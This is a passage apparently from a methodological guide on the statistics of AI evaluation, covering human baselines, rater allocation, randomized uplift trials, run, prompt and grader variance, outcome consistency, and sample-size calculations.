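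### Average adults, professionals, the best individual and the panel

| Baseline | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average adults | The model does better than a typical person on these tasks | A very low bar for specialist work that few adults can do at all |
| Professionals | The model meets the normal standard of an occupation on these tasks | Those with time to take a test may not be typical of the occupation |
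| Best individual | The model does better than everyone who took the test | The top score in a large group is partly luck |
| Panel | Somebody in the group can solve each task | The score rises with the size of the group, and no one person can match it |

The comparison group should depend on the claim being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, so neither a sample of the whole public nor a panel of experts would suit their definition. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can read scans needs to compare it with radiologists.

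Luck can inflate the best individual's score considerably. The 407 people in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions tried an average of about 33 grids each. If every person had the same 62% chance of solving each grid, the highest score among them would still be around 85%. An evaluator using the best individual as a baseline should retest the top scorers on new items and report only the retest scores.

Comparing a model with a panel of people is fair when the claim is about what people can do collectively or whether a task is solvable. It is unfair if the evaluator pools the results of nine people but counts only one run of the model. The evaluator can instead run the model nine times and credit it with every puzzle that at least two runs solve. This is still imperfect because repeated runs of one model tend to fail on the same puzzles, while different people bring different ideas.

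### Matching time, tools and incentives

People and models should work under the same conditions where possible, and the number of attempts is the easiest condition to match. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on the first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. On its evaluation puzzles, they averaged 47.8% with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 describes its scores as based on two attempts, but the human average it gives for ARC-AGI-1 is 64.2%, which is the three-attempt figure in *H-ARC*. With two attempts, people averaged almost the same on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2.

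Pay also affects the result. ARC-AGI-2 test-takers received $115–150 for the session plus $5 for each task they solved. Because the session lasted a fixed 90 minutes, anyone stuck on a hard task could earn more by moving on. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after a brief look counted as a failure. The 60% may therefore understate what the same people could do with more time and a reason to persist.

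For the successor benchmark, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar payment, but each person saw an environment only once and had a single attempt at it. The staff never mentioned AI, so participants weren't tempted to compete with it. The benchmark also measures efficiency, for which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the median person as the reference.

Tools are harder to match. A lawyer normally works with a database and colleagues, so testing lawyers closed-book against a model with web search is a poor guide to how they compare at legal work. An evaluator could remove the tools from both to measure raw reasoning, or give both their usual tools to measure performance on the job. Time limits can't be matched exactly, because a model can read in seconds what takes a person an hour. ARC Prize compares cost instead. Its figure for people is $17 per task, but that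 includes the fee for showing up, and ARC Prize believes the true figure is closer to $2–5.

Readers can judge these choices only if the evaluator reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends reporting the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. It also recommends that evaluators without a human baseline explain why. These recommendations apply to tests of other subjects too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

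### Long tasks that nobody has timed

Some evaluations measure models by how long tasks take people. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Every task therefore needs a human time. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimates for the other 26. The older set had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so the share fell from 43% to 16% as METR added longer tasks to keep up with stronger models.

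Paying skilled programmers for several days per task is expensive, and many give up, so the shortage is understandable. But if the estimated times for long tasks were twice the true times, a reported horizon of 12 hours could be closer to 6. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling tasks, families of similar tasks and runs, so the intervals don't reflect errors in the estimated times.

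The participants' incentives also matter. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a blog post, reports that METR gives little weight to its data on how often people succeed, because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues for using those data anyway and defines the horizon as the point where the model's success rate falls to the human rate. That measure gives Claude an absurdly long horizon, as the title *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows. According to a comment there, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if people with good incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks. The comment adds that this change would move the forecast date for human-level performance by less than a year, but that the horizon itself is useless until somebody collects better human data.

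### How many judges per item

When people judge answers, an evaluator with a fixed budget can buy many items with one rating each or fewer items with several. Let $N$ be the number of items, $K$ the number of ratings per item and $B = NK$ the budget. If the evaluator wants only the average rating, the formula for generalized accuracy applies, with raters in place of runs. For a fixed budget, the variance is then

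$$\frac{K\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between raters of the same item. It grows with $K$, so one rating per item is best. With invented variances of 0.05 and 0.15 and a budget of 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 1.4 points with one rating per item and 2.5 with ten. The formula assumes that items cost nothing. If writing an item costs 20 times as much as rating it, the best number of ratings per item is $\sqrt{20 \times 0.15/0.05}$, or about eight.

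But an average hides disagreement. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two comments can have the same majority label, "toxic", even though raters are much more divided about one than the other. Suppose raters split 60–40 on a comment, and one model predicts 60–40 while another predicts 95–5. Scoring by majority vote counts both models as correct. *Total variation*, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares, is 0 for the first model and 0.7 for the second.

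In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how the best number of raters per item depends on this choice of score. They built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of real ratings. It generates human ratings, then responses from model A, which answers exactly as the human population does, and model B, whose answers contain added noise. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of budget (100 to 50,000 ratings) and raters per item (1 to 500), and looked for the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between the models at least as large as the one observed if they were really the same.

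The table gives that budget at one level of noise, along with the number of raters per item that produced the lowest p-value.

| Simulated ratings | Majority vote: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
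| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to account for human disagreement, usually with more than ten raters per item. Evaluators usually use three to five, and this result is a good reason to doubt that practice when disagreement is part of what they want to measure. For majority-vote accuracy, one or two raters per item mostly did best.

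Using the largest numbers of raters per item suits a test of general ability poorly because it leaves too few items. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers about eight comments, and the last row leaves a single tweet. That works in the simulation because the simulated tweets hardly differ from one another, but eight real comments can't represent the variety of online speech. The team's confidence intervals for total variation were also narrower with fewer raters, and narrowest with one to eight per item on these five datasets. The team has not yet checked its recommendations on newly collected ratings.

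Other studies disagree about the trade-off, partly because they measure different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order. It found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice, which fits the formula for averages. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible.

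Real raters also judge many items each, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a follow-up to the Rochester and Google work, took this into account. On one measure of error, the best number of raters for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100, and the comparisons needed larger budgets. An evaluator should therefore first decide how to score disagreement, then run a small pilot to estimate both variances. Replacing the people with AI graders introduces other errors.

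### Randomized trials of people using AI

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is misleading if the most eager or skilled workers are more likely to adopt it. In a *randomized controlled trial*, researchers choose at random who gets the model, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines for such trials from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. A trial with fewer than 500 people that followed its advice would go roughly as follows.

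1. Define the target population by expertise in the subject and by *AI literacy*, or skill with AI tools.
2. Measure both before assigning anyone, then randomize within groups of similar people, so that experts don't end up mostly on one side by chance.
3. Give both sides the same interface apart from the AI features, and keep the same version of the model throughout.
4. Log who actually uses AI, because people in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones.
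5. Remove identifying details from the finished work, shuffle it, and have graders score it without knowing which side it came from.
6. Compare people by the side to which chance assigned them, whatever they did afterwards. This is *intention-to-treat* analysis.

Suppose that 60% of the AI group and 50% of the control group in a trial finish a task, and that a fifth of the control group secretly used AI. The intention-to-treat effect is 10 percentage points. Excluding the people who cheated would be a mistake because they may be the most resourceful people in the group. If everyone in the AI group used the model and assignment affected results only through its use, the effect on people who would follow either assignment is 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5 points. The guidelines recommend reporting this figure as a secondary check. They are based on long experience in other fields, but nobody has yet tested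 whether following them improves AI studies.

Randomization also can't control who agrees to take part. In a trial with data from early 2025, METR let experienced software developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval from 2% to 39% longer). A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

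METR considers the second set of results unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to about 8%, even with perfect randomization. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. If whole developers were assigned to work with or without AI, they would withhold fewer tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect.

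*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the emphasis on statistics altogether. After trying its protocol on volunteers, the team concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies, and that a rich description of how AI changes people's work is more useful to regulators and designers than a yes-or-no result. Description can show why a model helps or where people misuse it, and the 2026 guidelines also ask for interviews and screen recordings. But a regulator deciding whether a model makes novices substantially more capable needs an estimate of how much it helps them, and descriptions of a few volunteers can't provide one.

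## Variation from repeated runs, prompts and graders

The hypothetical model in the mathematics test solved 168 of 200 problems. If it took the same test again, it might solve 163 or 172. The model chooses its words partly at random, and the computers that run it can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes a word and everything after it. The score may also change if the evaluator words the instructions differently or a new grader rejects an answer that the first one accepted. Repeating the test unchanged shows only the variation from random output and hardware.

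### What extra runs can reduce

The error in generalized accuracy comes from the choice of items, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and from the luck of single runs. On an item that the model solves with probability $x_i$, that luck has variance $\sigma_i^2 = x_i(1-x_i)$, which is largest when the chance is 50%. Averaging $K$ independent runs divides only the luck by $K$, and averaging over $n$ items divides the sum by $n$:

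$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}.$$

Miller works through an example in which the model's chance $x$ of answering an item correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12, and the average of $x(1-x)$ is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The last column below applies his numbers to a test of 200 items.

| Runs per item | Variance per item | Reduction | Standard error, 200 items |
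|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | none | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | 1/3 | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | 1/2 | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9 | 5/9 | 2.4 points |
| No limit | 1/12 | 2/3 | 2.0 points |

Using six times as many items would cut the variance by 5/6 for the same number of runs, so adding items is better if they are easy to obtain. The evaluator shouldn't treat six runs on each of 200 items as 1,200 independent results. Runs on the same item form a cluster, so the standard error should be calculated from the 200 item averages.

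Some tests can be scored without any random variation between runs. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and its developer reveals the probability of each letter, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct letter as the score. This doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

The model also has to generate a new reply for each repeated run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a preprint on benchmarks that AI models grade, describes a study in which 99.8% of the repeated grading calls at first returned exact copies of earlier replies. The service that passed requests to the models had stored those replies, so run-to-run variance appeared to be zero. Identifiers attached to the replies showed that they were copies. Most papers don't give readers enough information to check for this kind of problem. In Anand's audit of 628 papers,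 human coders found that only 16.7% stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

### Why temperature zero is no cure

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation in the results, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature.

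If the model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every chance above 50% into certain success and every chance below 50% into certain failure. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run is no more precise than before, and extra runs no longer help. The expected score can also change. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score rises from 67% at normal temperature to 75% at temperature zero.

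Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran AI agents five times on every task, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users change the setting. Results still varied from run to run. They list rounding and the changing load on shared servers among the likely causes. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature zero.

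### Thirty problems and twenty runs

Variation between runs can matter a lot on small mathematics tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is the number that starts the random generator, and changing it here produces a new set of answers from the same model, whereas changing the training seed would produce a different model. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

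Scores varied across seeds by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe a range of 5 to 15 points as the standard deviation, but the standard deviation on AIME'24 can't exceed about 9 points if its 30 problems are independent and marked right or wrong. The larger figures are probably gaps between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's main results, which use ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 8 points.

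One of the models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. These figures give an estimated total variance per problem of 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. Run-to-run variation accounts for 30 × 0.048² = 0.069 of this, or about a third, and differences between problems account for the rest. With ten runs, the standard error is 1.5 points for accuracy on those 30 problems, but about 7 points for accuracy on competition problems of this kind in general. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Ten seeds make a score repeatable, but it remains a poor guide to accuracy on other problems.

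Some published gains largely disappeared when the tests were repeated. The Open-RS models, which were further trained versions of that DeepSeek model, had reported gains of 10–15%. Over ten seeds, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9%, practically the same as the DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, also trained from the DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors on the same problems. It also scored higher than the DeepSeek model on the following year's AIME.

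Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 also moved scores by up to 15 points. The best scores tended to come at higher temperatures, where runs varied more, so an evaluator who sets the temperature to zero for repeatability may understate what a model can do. Running the same model on five computer clusters gave averages up to 8 points apart. With ten seeds per cluster, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 4 points between the highest and lowest of five averages, so hardware probably explains only part of the 8-point gap.

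### An error that more items cannot remove

Every run in such a study uses one wording of the instructions. Suppose, in an invented example, that reasonable wordings of the same instructions shift a model's score by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who uses one wording gets one of those shifts on every item. If $\sigma_P$ is that standard deviation, $V$ the number of wordings and $SE_{\text{items}}$ the usual standard error, the total is

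$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V}}.$$

For a score of 84% with one run per item, the results are as follows.

| Items | Usual standard error | Total with one wording | Total with nine wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With one wording, the error never falls below 3 points. Using nine wordings lowers that minimum to 3/√9 = 1 point, and the evaluator can do this without extra runs by giving each wording to a random ninth of the items. Reporting only the best of the nine would instead bias the result. The minimum doesn't apply if the claim is only about one wording, such as the one built into a product.

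*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the effect in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three AI graders scored 4,676 of these contests, each using five wordings of the grading instructions. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value, then computed ordinary 95% intervals from one grader and one wording at a time. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with 100 contests, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result of a single combination.

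### Splitting the variation by source

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with many such sources of variation at once. It comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and on who marks the answers. The evaluator first runs a small *crossed* pilot, repeating every combination of item, prompt and grader several times, and estimates a variance component for each source. The evaluator then uses those components to predict the standard error of designs that nobody has run yet.

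Leaving out some smaller terms, the prediction for $n$ items, $V$ prompts, $J$ graders and $K$ runs of each combination is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{IG}^2}{nJ} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nVJK}.$$

$\sigma_G^2$ measures how much graders differ in overall strictness. The *interaction* $\sigma_{IG}^2$ measures how much they disagree about particular items, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining random variation between runs.

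Suppose a pilot for an essay test gives variance components, in squared percentage points, of 844 for items, 9 for prompts, 16 for graders, 144 for item-by-grader disagreement and 500 for luck. The evaluator can then compare ways of spending roughly the same budget.

| Design | Graded answers | Predicted standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 prompt, 1 grader, 1 run | 200 | 5.7 points |
| The same with 10 runs | 2,000 | 5.5 points |
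| The same with 2,000 items | 2,000 | 5.1 points |
| 200 items, 3 prompts, 3 graders, 1 run of each combination | 1,800 | 3.6 points |

Although prompts and graders have the smallest variance components, they cause most of the error in the first design, because the test averages over 200 items but uses only one prompt and one grader.

The pilot limits how accurate the predictions can be, and pilots usually include few prompts and graders. If the standard deviation in strictness is estimated at 4 points from three graders, the 95% interval for the true figure runs from about 2 to 25. This can show that graders are worth investigating, but it can't support a precise error bar. The prompts also need to be reasonable versions of the same request. Messing warns that paraphrases written by a language model may be more alike than wordings that different people would choose, and so understate the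 prompt component.

### A safety test and a multiple-choice test

Messing calls his version of the method *Total Evaluation Error*. He first applied it to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models' answers cross safety lines on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. The items were 141 answers from four models. Three AI graders each judged every answer as safe or unsafe, using every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures. Each combination was repeated eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

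Item-by-grader disagreement was the largest source of variance in individual judgements, at 43.9%. The graders called 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mostly about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

Averaging over all 141 items changes each source's share of the variance, because disagreements about particular answers partly cancel out while a grader's general strictness doesn't. The choice of graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, differences between items within a hazard category for 20.8%, and item-by-grader disagreement for 16.7%. Graders' differing reactions to the wording accounted for another 12.4%, but the wording had almost no effect of its own.

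Messing predicted that three wordings and three graders with no repeats would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single pass. Adding two more wordings and all eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the single pass and reduce the error by only another 5%.

The result was very different on MMLU, where an answer key replaces the graders. Messing ran three models on 200 of its questions with four prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. About 80% of the variance of the average came from differences between questions and subject categories, and only 2.7% from everything involving the prompt, so the best use of extra money for this test was to add questions.

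That small prompt effect depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing had tried a fifth wording that did not ask for an answer letter, and many replies ran until they hit the length limit. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Sclar and colleagues (2024), whom he cites, found that formatting choices could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. These results are compatible because carefully paraphrasing a clear instruction may have little effect, even though a change that interferes with the answer format has a large one.

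The percentages for AILuminate are less certain than their ranking. Messing's linear model suits yes-or-no results with rates between about 30% and 70%, and here the rate was 94%. The judge-related terms together made up 73% of the variance of the average, and between 68% and 83% when he left out any one grader, so the main finding doesn't depend on any one grader. The demonstrations cover only English tasks and models that companies run on their own servers. They leave out ambiguous tasks that need open-ended reasoning, and they don't isolate the variation from a model's reasoning before it answers. The method can't show which grader is right or whether the items cover what the benchmark is meant to measure. Messing works under contract for MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate and paid his salary for the research.

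### Graders that are strict and graders that have favourites

A strict grader lowers every model's score, which is a serious problem for a claim such as "94% of this model's answers are safe" but doesn't affect a comparison between two models if the same grader marks both. A grader distorts a comparison when it scores one model's style more favorably than other graders do. Anand's analysis measures this model-by-grader interaction directly, while Messing's doesn't capture it.

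Anand had nine AI graders score the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on questions from several chatbot benchmarks. He measures reliability as the share of variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. With one grader and an unlimited number of items, it approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{SG}^2},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{SG}^2$ the system-by-grader interaction. No number of items can raise it further. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions, this ceiling was 0.60. The usual standard for adequate reliability is 0.80.

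The ceiling depends on which graders are on the panel. Anand had deliberately included a weak grader and an outdated one. With only the six current-generation graders, the ceiling for MT-Bench rose to just under 0.80, and the ceilings for the other three question sets were above 0.80. The measure also falls when the systems are close in ability, because there is less real difference to detect.

Changing the grader's task helped more than adding graders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when graders chose the better of two answers instead of marking each from 0 to 5, though Anand tested this on only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the grader has to see every pair in both orders.

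Repeating the grading can't correct a grader's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay marking, found that nine of twelve AI graders reached a reliability of 0.80 after marking once, and the other three after marking twice. But the graders' marks were biased in different directions, and repeating the marking only made each biased estimate more precise. To find such errors, an evaluator needs answers whose correct marks are known, or a sample marked by qualified people.

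### When consistency is itself an ability

An evaluation for people who rely on a model may need to measure variation between runs, which has so far been treated as a nuisance to average away. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of their runs across 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task on any run.

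| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 70% | 17% |

An owner can learn which tasks not to give agent A. Agent B might fail on any task, but it is the better choice if an easy check can identify the successful run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar distinction and asks NIST to recommend reporting the variance between runs on each task, as well as the average.

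The same group's research turns this into a score. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent solves task $t$, and $T$ is the number of tasks, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

The score is 1 for agent A and, over very many runs, 0.16 for agent B. With only five runs, agent B would score about 0.33 on average, because results from a few runs often look more consistent than the underlying chance of success implies. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, instead of the 0 it would approach over very many. Evaluators should therefore compare these scores only between agents with the same number of runs.

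Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked. Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The study used only one harness per benchmark and only 26 τ-bench tasks, so its findings about particular models are less certain than the general pattern.

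Accuracy has to be very high before it guarantees high consistency. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs must have a consistency of at least 0.96, but at 90% accuracy it can be as low as 0.64. An agent can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that fails every task on every run scores a perfect 1. Evaluators should therefore report both measures.

How much variation between runs matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a coding assistant, whose user reviews each suggestion, with a customer-service agent that issues refunds unattended. A 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for the assistant but unacceptable for the refund agent. For the refund agent, the estimand should be something like the share of tasks it completes on every one of a stated number of runs, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

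## How many tasks and runs an evaluation needs

Suppose two models take the invented test of 200 mathematics problems, with one run per problem. Model A solves 84% and model B solves 80%. An evaluator makes a *false positive* error by announcing that A is better when the two models are equally good over the wider population of problems, and a *false negative* error by announcing that there is no difference when A is better. By convention, evaluators accept false positives in 5% of the comparisons where no difference exists. They write this rate as α and the rate of false negatives as β.

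*Power* is 1 − β, the probability that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that an evaluation detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. If it is 7 points, the test will usually miss an improvement of 3 points, and a result of "no significant difference" will be weak evidence that the models are equally good. It is much better to calculate the minimum detectable difference before paying for the runs.

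### Comparing two models on the same items

The two models' results on the 200 problems might look like this:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 150 | 18 |
| A fails | 10 | 22 |

Mostly the same problems are easy for both models, so a sample that happens to include more easy problems raises both scores. A *paired comparison* removes much of this shared variation by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each problem. Here the difference is +1 on 18 problems, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest. The differences have a variance of 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.138, which gives a standard error of √(0.138/200), or 2.6 points.

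An evaluator who treated the results as two separate tests would get 3.8 points. Miller relates the two calculations by

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' scores across items, about 0.53 in this example. Pairing narrows the 95% interval for the 4-point difference from between −3.5 and 11.5 points to between −1.2 and 9.2. It costs nothing extra, but it does require item-level results, and developers often publish only averages.

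The test is still too small. If A's true advantage were 3 points, the paired comparison would detect it only about 21% of the time. An observed difference has to exceed 5.2 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favor would overstate that advantage. Striking results from small tests therefore deserve particular suspicion.

### Miller's sample-size formula

For a paired comparison, Miller calculates the number of items as

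$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

- $n$ is the number of independent items.
- $\delta$ is the minimum detectable difference. Because the formula squares it, halving it takes four times as many items.
- $z_{\alpha/2}$ is how many standard errors from zero the observed difference must be to count as significant. It is 1.96 when α is 5%.
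- $z_\beta$ allows for bad luck. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would fall short of the threshold. Adding 0.84 raises the power to 80%, and adding 1.28 raises it to 90%.
- $\omega^2$ is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. It would be zero if A were better by the same amount on every item.
- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between runs on the same item, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs per item.

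The formula follows from setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$.

In his first example, Miller again assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, which gives a variance of 1/12. He sets $\omega^2$ at 1/9, which is correct if the correlation between the models is 1/3, since 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/36 = 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power then requires 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 items. Miller states a correlation of 0.5, but that would make $\omega^2$ 1/12 and the number of items about 727. Based on the larger figure, he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

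The figure of 969 assumes no variation between runs, because the example scores answers by their probabilities. If each model instead answered each question once and was marked right or wrong, the two σ² terms would add 1/6 each and the evaluator would need about 3,880 questions.

Miller's second example includes those terms and fixes the test at 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Turned around, the formula gives the minimum detectable difference:

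| Runs per item | Sum of the variances | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.444 | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60 = 0.144 | 7.5 points |
| No limit | 1/9 = 0.111 | 6.6 points |

The first two differences are Miller's figures, which he truncates to one decimal place (to two decimals, they are 13.27 and 7.57). He uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower the differences to 12.9 and 6.8 points. Ten runs on 198 items require 1,980 answers from each model. With the same number of answers, one run on each of 1,980 different items would detect a difference of 4.2 points, if the evaluator could find that many items.

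Evaluators have to estimate the variances from earlier results, ideally with many runs per item, and these estimates can be poor. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* used several statistical methods to estimate how much of the variation on each benchmark comes from differences between models. For a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the estimates ranged from 3% to 27%.

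Items from one source, such as variants of the same problem, provide less information than unrelated items, but evaluators can sometimes predict the loss in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on a set of school mathematics problems. The score on 100 items had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the items came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The paper used a pilot on 15 other questions to predict that the error would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Both factors are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

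For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used public results from ten earlier systems to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system. The prediction was accurate to within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. The loss varied much more for individual systems, so evaluators should recalculate the precision once they have the new system's results.

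### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, depends on the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual results. The approximation can be bad when there are few results. If a model solves all ten tasks in a test, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still fail on other tasks.

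Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

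A miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% is a fairly mild failure, but the rate rises quickly as tests shrink. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every score from 0 to 10 on a ten-item test is equally likely. Scores of 0 and 10 produce intervals of zero width, which miss the true rate, so at least 2 in 11 intervals (18%) miss.

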